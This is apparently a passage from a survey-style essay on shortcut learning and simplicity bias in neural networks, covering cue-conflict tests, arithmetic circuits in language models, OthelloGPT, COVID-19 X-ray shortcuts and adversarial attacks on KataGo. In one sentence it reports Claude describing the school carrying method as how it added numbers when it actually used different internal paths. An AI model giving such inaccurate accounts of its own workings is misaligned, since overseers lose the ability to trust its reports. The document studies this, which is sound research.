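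For more than 500 steps, the model follows x₁ whenever the two features disagree, and its accuracy stays at 95%. But w₂ keeps growing, and once x₂ contributes more to the score than x₁, accuracy jumps to 99%. By the end of training, x₂ contributes about 4.6 and x₁ about 2.9. So in logistic regression the difference in scale only delays the switch to x₂. If both features had values of +1 and −1, x₂ would have contributed more from the first step.

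### When the delay becomes lasting

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the effect in which one feature leaves little gradient for another. In *Gradient Starvation* (2020), a small neural network was trained to separate two groups of points on a plane. Moving the points slightly made it possible to separate them by horizontal position alone, and the network then ignored their vertical position. Longer training and several standard changes to the method made no difference.

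Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues found a similar difference between linear and nonlinear models. They compared each trained model with the statistically best classifier for the same data, since relying on a less predictive feature is sometimes reasonable. Linear models relied on the two features in about the right proportion. Adding a single layer of nonlinear units biased a model towards the more available feature, and deeper networks were more biased. In one test, a feature that was right 85% of the time but amplified 64-fold had too much influence compared with one that was right 90% of the time.

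They also derived a condition for a simplified, very wide network with one nonlinear layer. Let a be a feature's amplification and μ a measure of how far apart the feature's average values are for the two labels, which increases with its predictivity. The network is biased towards the more available feature, s, and away from the other feature, c, when:

aₛ × μₛ > a꜀ × μ꜀

For features that are right 85% and 90% of the time, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28. An amplification of more than 1.28 / 1.04, or about 1.24, would therefore tip the bias towards the less accurate feature. The formula gives only the direction of the bias, not its size, which could be very small at that point.

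In pictures, a cue can be more available because it covers more pixels. The researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square. It relied too much on the colour of the larger object, even when the smaller one's colour was more predictive. They then used Waterbirds, a dataset in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Accuracy on birds shown against the less usual background rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed parts of the background or removed the background's colour. Texture may have a similar advantage over outline, since it covers the whole surface of an object.

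### Simple cues and local cues

Networks can ignore a useful cue altogether if a simpler one is available. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) made pictures with a handwritten digit above a small photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the two classes apart.

When trained on digits paired with photographs of cars or trucks, four standard image networks learned only the digits. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. Yet one of these networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

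The researchers also made artificial data in which the simple cue allowed 95% accuracy and each of the more complex cues allowed 100%. They measured simplicity by the number of straight pieces needed to draw the boundary between the classes, which was one for the simple cue and six for each of the others. The networks used only the simple cue and scored about 95%. Networks trained without that cue reached 100%.

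These results show that simplicity bias can be extreme, but not that it usually is. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial datasets because researchers have no general definition of a feature. Few real tasks offer a cue as easy to learn as the difference between a zero and a one. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) describes a large body of research that credits simplicity bias with helping networks do well on new data.

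Training can even favour the intended solution. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on calculations such as "2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96", in which numbers wrap around at 97. A model can get the last number from the middle step, which takes one operation, or from the original problem, which takes two. Both routes give the same answer if the training data has no errors.

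When the researchers changed the middle step, models trained on clean data changed their final answer to match. They had learned to use the written reasoning, which in this case was both the simpler rule and the intended one. Models still used the written reasoning when a few of the middle steps in the training data were wrong. Above a certain error rate, they began to skip the middle step and work from the original problem.

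Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) found in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* that simple cues can dominate early in training and then lose their influence. They trained image networks normally and tested them during training on altered pictures. Some pictures kept their original content but were given another category's average pixel values and typical relations between pairs of pixels. For example, a picture of an aeroplane might get the pixel statistics of trucks.

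After about 1,000 of 65,536 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of these pictures to the category whose statistics they had been given. If it had recognised the original objects, the figure would have been well below the 10% expected from guessing. The effect faded with further training. For part of training, the networks also classified artificial pictures that matched a category only in these statistics, although the pictures looked nothing like aeroplanes or trucks to a person.

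Language models went through a similar phase. Pythia models first became better at predicting artificial text that reproduced only the frequencies of single tokens or pairs of tokens. They began to get worse at it between 64 and 256 training steps, then improved again after about 1,000. Belrose and colleagues attribute the second improvement to the models' growing ability to pick up patterns from the preceding text.

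However, a simple statistic is not always local, since the relation between two pixels is simple even if they are at opposite edges of the picture. These experiments show that networks tend to learn simple statistics first. This supports the idea that they learn local cues first, but only where the local cues are also the simple ones.

### Pretraining on shuffled sentences

In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much a language model needs to learn about word order from its general training. They pretrained copies of RoBERTa to fill in missing words in text from books and Wikipedia. For some copies, they first shuffled the words within each sentence, which preserves which words occur together but removes most of the grammar. They then fine-tuned every copy on unshuffled examples.

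The table gives accuracy on MNLI and on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words also have the same meaning.

| Pretraining | MNLI (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, but with some four-word runs kept together | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Fully shuffled sentences | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Random words with natural frequencies | 71.9 | 58.6 |
| Normal text, but no information about word positions | 63.4 | 57.2 |
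| None | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Fully shuffling word order in the pretraining data lowered scores by only 3.5 points on MNLI and 4.8 on PAWS. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining works largely because models learn which words occur together, and that many language tests require little knowledge of grammar.

PAWS depends on word order, so its result needs a different explanation. The model pretrained on shuffled sentences scored almost 90% because it could still learn about order during fine-tuning. The copy with no information about positions in either pretraining or fine-tuning did little better than one with no pretraining. The experiment therefore shows that RoBERTa didn't need normal word order in pretraining, but not that it could do the tasks without word order.

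*Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022) later reported that the shuffled models still contained information about natural word order. This was partly because the experimenters had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a long word stayed in sequence. Some information survives even when the tokens themselves are shuffled, because sentence length is related to which tokens occur. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) also gives this explanation.

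The result also concerns RoBERTa, which fills gaps in a text. Most developers no longer use this kind of model for general-purpose systems, and today's chat models predict the next token instead. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that shuffling the preceding tokens made a next-token model's predictions much worse. That test shuffled the input of a trained model rather than its training text, so it shows that the model relies on word order but not what it would have learned from shuffled text.

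### More data and more varied data

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network should move from a shortcut to a better rule. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule predicts badly. For N examples:

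total cost = L + N × D

L is the length of the rule in bits, and D is the average number of extra bits per example, compared with a perfect prediction of the probabilities. Here are some invented values for a task in which a network has to classify coloured digits:

| Rule | L | D |
|---|---|---|
| Use the colour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Use the digit's shape | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Use everything, including watermarks | 10,000 | 0 |

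The colour rule has the lowest total up to (1,000 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 2,250 examples. The shape rule then has the lowest total up to (10,000 − 1,000) / 0.1 = 90,000 examples, after which learning the watermarks does. If more varied training data made colour less reliable and raised its D to 1, the switch from colour to shape would come at 1,000 examples.

So adding data first helps a network drop a simple shortcut, but may later lead it to learn a complicated cue that doesn't work elsewhere. Marty and colleagues tested this with real networks on handwritten digits, whose colours and watermarks varied between groups of pictures. The networks switched cues in the order the theory predicted.

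The watermark was a pattern in a single column of pixels at the edge of the picture. Although this cue is very local, a network had to memorise many different patterns to use it. The theory therefore predicts that a network will learn the digit's shape before the watermark, which one would not expect if training always favoured local cues.

More data doesn't always help a network learn a difficult rule. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on strings of bits labelled by whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones. This rule is hard to learn because no smaller group of bits gives any information about the label. Transformers coped well with wrong labels in the training data but struggled with long strings, even when every label was right. Simpler, fully connected networks handled long strings better but coped worse with wrong labels, and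 they improved steadily with more data.

Giving a transformer more distinct examples sometimes lowered its final accuracy when the number of training steps was fixed. In one comparison, doubling the network's width and the number of steps while using 30 times as many examples made the results worse. The transformer's accuracy was often low even on the training examples, so the problem was slow learning rather than a failure to generalise. Training for more steps on larger datasets reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

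The effect of model size is also inconsistent. Belrose and colleagues found that size made very little difference to when their image networks learned simple statistics and moved beyond them. In Bandel and colleagues' experiments, however, larger language models made much better use of the few MNLI examples that contradict the word-overlap rule.

### Self-supervision and language

In self-supervised learning, a network trains on a task built from the pictures themselves, without category labels. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith compared several such tasks, retraining only the final layers of each network to name objects. ResNet-50's shape bias was 22% after ordinary training with labels. It rose to 32% when the network instead learned to tell how far a picture had been rotated. With SimCLR, which trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same picture, it was 37%.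 But with another self-supervised task, it was only 14%.

Most of SimCLR's advantage probably came from the alterations. When the researchers applied the same alterations during ordinary training with labels, shape bias rose to 40%, slightly higher than with SimCLR. Contrastive learning methods, such as SimCLR, also increased the preference for shape on the newer test by Kim and colleagues. They found that more accurate networks tended to make better use of both shape and texture, which suggests that shifting a network from one cue to the other is the wrong aim for ordinary pictures.

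The order in which a network sees different kinds of picture may also matter. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compared networks trained on the same image collections with and without a programme modelled on the development of human sight. The programme made the networks rely more on shape.

Language supervision has also helped, but in one recent test it left most of the problem unsolved. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* used a language model in two ways while training image classifiers. One method trained a network to represent two categories similarly if their written descriptions were similar. The other passed the image features through a frozen part of the language model. The researchers tried both methods on data with strong shortcuts, including Waterbirds and a set of portraits in which almost all the blonde people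 in the training data were women and almost all the others were men. The table gives accuracy on groups for which the shortcut gave the wrong answer.

| Group | No language (%) | Descriptions (%) | Frozen language model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women who are not blonde | 27.7 | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Blonde men | 56.4 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| Land birds on water | 40.8 | 47.6 | 46.1 |
| Water birds on land | 12.5 | 18.2 | 20.2 |

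Accuracy improved for every group, and the gain for women who are not blonde was large. But a network that gets 20% of the water birds on land right is still mostly relying on the background, since random guessing between the two classes would get half of them right.

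## What the computations inside models show

Cue-conflict tests and training experiments work best when a researcher can guess which cue a model might use, and they help less if the model has thousands of narrow rules that nobody has listed. A model that subtracts correctly may be following a general procedure, like the one children learn at school, or combining many rules that each apply to some of the problems. If the rules cover the test well, the answers will be the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, points out that two models with identical behaviour may compute their answers in radically different ways.

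### Switching parts off

Researchers can read and change every number inside a model if they have access to it. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and thousands of neurons, which each produce a single number called an activation. A typical study has four steps:

1. Find a component that seems to matter for a task.
2. Predict what it does, such as raising the scores of even numbers.
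3. Switch it off, or replace its activation with one from a different prompt.
4. Check whether the model's answers change as predicted, and only where they should.

Many studies also use probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is there but not that the model uses it. Similarly, a cue can be enough to achieve a score even if the model doesn't rely on it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), probes worked well on OLMo-2-1B, a small language model, but changing the activations did not have the predicted effect.

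Researchers have explained some very small models in detail. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a one-layer transformer trained only to add. The model processed digit positions in parallel, using different methods for different positions. Their analysis explained why it did badly on one rare kind of sum. Large language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and may learn it differently.

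### How narrow rules can solve a subtraction

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on short problems such as "226 − 68 =". To find the important components, the researchers ran the model on a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =", and copied the activations from that run into the subtraction run, one component at a time. A component counted as important if this made 38 more likely as the answer, or 158 less likely. A few attention heads moved information about the numbers and the minus sign to the last position, where neurons in the second half of the model produced the answer.

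Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. No single rule like this can pick out 158, but several together can. In this simplified example, each rule adds one point to every answer that fits it. The first rule matches the real neuron, and the others are invented.

| Rule | 148 | 153 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
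|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Between 130 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Remainder of 3 when divided by 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, gets all four points. The model can apply these rules without knowing the answer. The result must be even because both numbers are even, and their rough sizes give its range. Dividing 226 and 68 by 5 leaves remainders of 1 and 3, and 1 − 3 = −2, which is equivalent to a remainder of 3.

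These rules are narrow, but not all of them are local cues. A neuron can detect that 226 is even without using the other number, but the range of the answer depends on both numbers.

Nikankin and colleagues measured how much of the model's performance the components they had found could explain:

F = (score with only these components − score with none) / (score of the full model − score with none)

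This score has the same form as retained performance (R) and averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations. It measures how strongly the model favours the right answer on problems it already gets right, so 0.96 doesn't mean 96% accuracy. Keeping only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later layers still preserved most of the score.

An automatic procedure classified 91% of these neurons as following a recognisable rule. It required only a 60% overlap between the problems that most activated a neuron and those the rule predicted, so some matches may be loose.

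Tests that switched off neurons are better evidence that the model uses the rules. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where that type applied, and by less on other problems. They then chose neurons using all the rules that applied to a particular problem. In Pythia, switching off 25 of these neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero at every stage of training they examined, a much larger drop than switching off random neurons caused.

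On average, more neurons were relevant to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. But the neurons' combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. However, Llama 3 treats each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it doesn't receive the separate digits needed for the digit-by-digit method taught in school. The researchers note that models with one token per digit might work differently.

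### Adding months

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more unified mechanism in a closely related model, Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which month is six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses largely the same neurons to add ordinary numbers, weekdays and hours.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the study, explains how the addition works. The model represents a number by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and several larger numbers, and adds each kind of remainder separately. For 6 + 8:

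- Divided by 2, the remainders are 0 and 0, which add up to 0.
- Divided by 5, they are 1 and 3, which add up to 4.
- Divided by 10, they are 6 and 8, which add up to 14, leaving 4.

With the larger divisors, 20, 50 and 100, the remainders identify 14 among the numbers below 100, but numbers 100 apart have the same remainders for all of these divisors. When the researchers copied activations from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model became more likely to answer 14 but also 114, which is consistent with these shared remainders.

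Much of the model's accuracy on ordinary addition depends on 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%. When all the other neurons in that layer were switched off instead, accuracy was still 86%. The rest of the model was intact in both tests, so these 28 neurons can't add by themselves.

The model can also add correctly and still give the wrong month. When it wrongly answered a question such as what month comes twenty months after October, copying its activations from that question into an addition problem produced the correct sum 63% of the time. So the error often came after the addition, when the model converted a number like 30 into a month.

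Nikankin and colleagues had also found neurons that respond to remainders. Feucht and colleagues add evidence that such neurons form a number system and serve several tasks, which would be surprising if they were a collection of unrelated rules. But to change the model's answers by editing the remainders, the researchers had to make the edited signals about ten times stronger than normal. Goodfire calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

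Other studies describe the arithmetic differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in the same model.

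### Parallel paths and planned rhymes in Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of it in which 30 million "features" replace the neurons. Features are easier to interpret than neurons because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. The researchers traced how features influenced one another in the copy, then tested their conclusions by changing the corresponding activations in the original model.

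Claude added 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done this, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which is not the method it had used.

The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was also active in tables of astronomical measurements, spreadsheets and lists of references. In one list, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. The model can apply a very narrow rule about two final digits in many different situations.

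Lindsey and colleagues also found intermediate steps in answers to factual questions. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activated features for Texas and then for Austin. Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to Sacramento. Dallas also connected directly to Austin, so both a shortcut and two-step reasoning contributed to the answer.

In another test, Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed both the final word and the words leading up to it. When the researchers activated features for a chosen word in 25 other poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. Claude therefore sometimes plans ahead, even though it writes one token at a time. But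 the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report something similar in Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*). Its network represents good future moves, and in some positions its choice of move depends on those representations.

### The Othello dispute

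In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer trained only on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. The model almost always predicted legal moves, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

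Probes could read the contents of each square on the Othello board from the model's activations. When researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board. Both results supported the claim that the model keeps and uses an internal representation of the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that seven language models trained on Othello all learned the board's layout.

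*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, examines how the model works out the board and the legal moves. It describes one rule that applies when a player has just moved to square A4 and the next two squares, B4 and C4, are occupied. The rule makes the model more likely to treat B4, C4 and D4 as belonging to that player. This is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct it. To find legal moves, the model has neurons that detect particular lines of discs. Neurons in three layers almost perfectly detected about three quarters of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal.

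In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) searched for such rules automatically and found that short sets of logical conditions described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer fairly well. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced those neurons with their descriptions, but not when they removed the neurons. The other neurons probably do something less like following explicit rules.

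The researchers also switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time, excluding squares near the centre. The probability of the affected move fell by 6.2 percentage points on average when that pattern made the move legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The neurons thus have some of the predicted effect, but the model must also have other ways to find the move.

These findings are compatible with the earlier ones, because the model can compute a usable representation of the board from many local rules.

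### Orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted their positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (here R² is the share of the variation explained, not retained performance). The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, which gives the force between a planet of mass m₁ and a sun of mass m₂ at distance r:

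F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Researchers trained the model further to predict gravitational force from the orbits, then searched for the formula that best described its predictions. For one group of solar systems, the search produced a formula in which the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of the planet's mass. For each of the other groups, it produced a different, equally meaningless formula. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

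The experiment tested how the model learned a new task, and showed that predicting orbits almost perfectly did not help it learn Newton's law. The experiment did not examine the computations inside the model.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the data format. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so the model had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary numbers and simpler simulated orbits, and varied how many past positions the model could use.

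With 100 past positions, probes could read the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly from the activations, but the force less well. With only two, they could read the force almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). There is a simple reason to expect this. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately:

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the effect of gravity. A model given only two positions therefore has to compute something close to the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

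Here the rule that uses less of the input is closer to the physical law, so a local rule isn't necessarily shallow. But the models with longer histories made better predictions, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise. The study relied on probes and did not test whether changing the force represented in the activations would change the predicted orbit.

Vafa and colleagues also took models that had learned Othello and trained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task.

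### When a collection of rules is enough

One reader of the Othello report objected that the same computation can be both a collection of local checks and an algorithm. A normal program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks. If a computer made them all at once, as a transformer does within a layer, they might look unrelated. The reader suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. One can for legal moves in Othello, since all 1,036 patterns follow from one sentence about trapped discs.

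The rules can be described briefly, but the model might still have learned each pattern separately from examples instead of learning one general rule. Researchers could test this by removing from the training data every game in which one particular pattern made a move legal. The model would probably miss such moves if it had learned a separate rule for each pattern, but would find them if it had learned a general rule. McCoy and colleagues used the same approach when they withheld sentence types from BERT.

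Whether local patterns are enough also depends on whether the task has a size limit. Othello has a fixed board, so a model with a complete set of correct patterns can find the legal moves in any position. Addition problems can be any length, and rules about answers between 150 and 180 don't help with twelve-digit numbers. The school method works for numbers of any length, using only the sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

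Another reader pointed out that working out an Othello board move by move can take up to 60 sequential steps, while the model has only eight layers. With so few layers, applying many approximate rules in parallel may be close to the best the model can do.

### How little researchers have explained

Lindsey and colleagues say their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and they chose their published examples from the successes. The 28 neurons in Llama make up 0.2% of the neurons in one layer and about 0.006% of those in the whole model. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what researchers understand about them may widen as models grow.

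Nobody can say what share of a large model's competence comes from narrow rules. Most of the arithmetic experiments required an immediate answer, whereas leading models now often write out their reasoning first. A model that can't add two long numbers in one pass might still add them digit by digit in writing.

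## Judging whether a model has a general capability

A model has a general capability if it can do a task across the situations in which the task can arise, including those where familiar cues are absent. People often infer this from a high test score. The inference needs five premises, and different experiments test different ones:

| Premise | What tests it |
|---|---|
| Guessing could not produce the score. | Correction for chance |
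| The model had not already seen the answers. | Newly written items, searches of the training text |
| A system without the ability could not reach the score. | Restricted models, partial-input tests |
| This model used the ability. | Cue-conflict tests, removal of a cue, studies of internal computation |
| What the model did on the test also works elsewhere. | New settings, deliberate searches for failures |

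If guessing, recall and shallow cues could not have produced a model's test score, the model must have used the ability being tested. But cues are often enough for a good score, and then an experimenter has to find out how that particular model gets its answers. Training experiments help predict this by showing which cues a network tends to learn, but they don't show what a finished model does.

If a model could have used shallow cues to solve a benchmark, a high score doesn't by itself show that it has the general capability, but it may still have it. MNLI is full of words that give away the answer, yet eight language models scored 93 to 98% on new items without them. Models with similar benchmark scores can also differ in capability. Two vision transformers with almost equal ImageNet scores differed widely in how well they recognised animals by the arrangement of their parts.

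### X-rays from new hospitals

In 2020, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a similar system and tested it on X-rays from other hospitals.

The researchers used the same kind of training data as the earlier groups. The images of infected patients came from a collection of 408 X-rays gathered from scientific publications and websites. The other images came from a set of 112,120 X-rays published by a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly, and a network could get every answer right by recognising where an image came from.

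The network did well on new images from these sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance, presumably half of its advantage over guessing, on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the original ones, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from the same region.

A drop like this could have a cause other than reliance on shallow cues, since published X-rays may show more obvious disease than those of patients who simply tested positive. The researchers recalculated the results, counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained. Simpler networks also showed a drop.

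To test directly whether the network relied on such cues, the researchers swapped the small letters marking the left or right side of the body between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the image without COVID-19 and fell by a factor of about 280 for the other. When the researchers instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold.

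DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease. Half of it disappeared at the new hospitals, and some of the rest could have come from cues that work in both places, such as how the patient was positioned. They showed that such cues carry over but did not measure how much they contributed, so their conclusion is a reasonable inference. More generally, they argue that a model can pass a test at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut.

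Larger datasets don't necessarily solve the problem. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three institutions, yet its pneumonia classifier recognised hospitals by a metal token. Janizek explained in an article by the Allen School (2021), the researchers' department, that the usual statistical corrections also fail when the source of an image and the diagnosis match perfectly. DeGrave thought that clinical use of the COVID-19 models was rare or nonexistent.

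Other medical systems have done much better at new sites. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviews six studies published between 2022 and 2025. Several report AUC, the probability that a system ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A system that distinguished COVID-19, influenza and healthy lungs in CT scans had an AUC of 0.91 on familiar data and 0.90 on outside data, so it kept about 98% of its advantage over guessing. A prostate cancer detector went from 0.95 to 0.91, keeping 91% of its advantage. A detector of multiple sclerosis lesions reached 0.933 on outside data when its training included artificial images, but only 0.836 without them. So medical classifiers can work well at new hospitals, although these tests could miss a system's reliance on cues that the old and new sites share.

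### Superhuman Go programs and rings of stones

Another way to test how far an ability extends is to search deliberately for situations in which it fails, rather than rely on changes that nobody designed to cause errors, such as new hospitals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues did this with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a group of enemy stones by surrounding it completely.

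The researchers trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker could consult KataGo's network while planning, but it could only place stones or pass, like any player. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers added a special rule to block this and trained the attacker again.

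The attacker learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo didn't defend the ring until it was too late. The attacker won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It still won 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, far more than KataGo needs to beat the best human players.

The attacker lost even to amateurs, while KataGo can beat professionals. People could also learn the trick and use it to consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

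KataGo's developer later added positions from such games to its training. According to *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), a new attacker still won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. The developer then trained KataGo on more of these positions, but another attacker won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used a large amount of search. This attacker's rings were bigger and more oblong than the original ones. The training made the attack harder, but KataGo apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring better than rings in general.

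A Go player has to follow a ring of stones all the way round to see that it is in danger. A network that judges groups by small sections of the board could therefore miss the danger, but the win rates don't show that this caused the failure.

Despite these defeats, KataGo is still superhuman in the positions that come up when both sides try to play good Go. Any imperfect player has weak spots, as Wang and colleagues point out, and a program trained to find them is a much harder test than a random sample of games. But the positions where KataGo lost are easy for people, and an enormous number of ordinary games had not revealed the weakness. A claim that KataGo is superhuman therefore has to specify the opponents, because it holds against players who try to play well but failed against a program trained to find its weak spots.

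### Right answers from unintended rules

The X-ray and Go studies looked for situations in which a model's answers became wrong. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for correct answers that a model had reached for bad reasons. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved only 25% of these puzzles.

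The researchers asked three newer models for the finished grid and the rule in words. The models received the grids either as pictures or as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The researchers then judged by hand whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that also fitted the examples, or wrong.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the objects by size, then by the digit that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong final grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 found the digits that occurred least often and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

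The table shows results for models that could also run Python code. The last column gives the share of correct answers that came with an unintended or wrong rule. The figures for models are for text, and those for people are for pictures.

| | Correct grids, text (%) | Correct grids, pictures (%) | Intended rules, pictures (%) | Correct grid but other rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 29.2 | 40.0 | 27 |
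| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 5.8 | 23.5 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 6.9 | 14.4 | 19 |
| People | – | 73.0 | – | 7 |

With text, o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but its score overstated how often it had found the intended rule. With pictures, the scores understated this, because all three models found the rule more often than they produced the right grid. For example, they often misjudged the grid's size.

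The gap between 27% and 7% is less certain than it looks. About 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended, the figure for people would be about 26%. People also saw colours, so they couldn't have used the digits.

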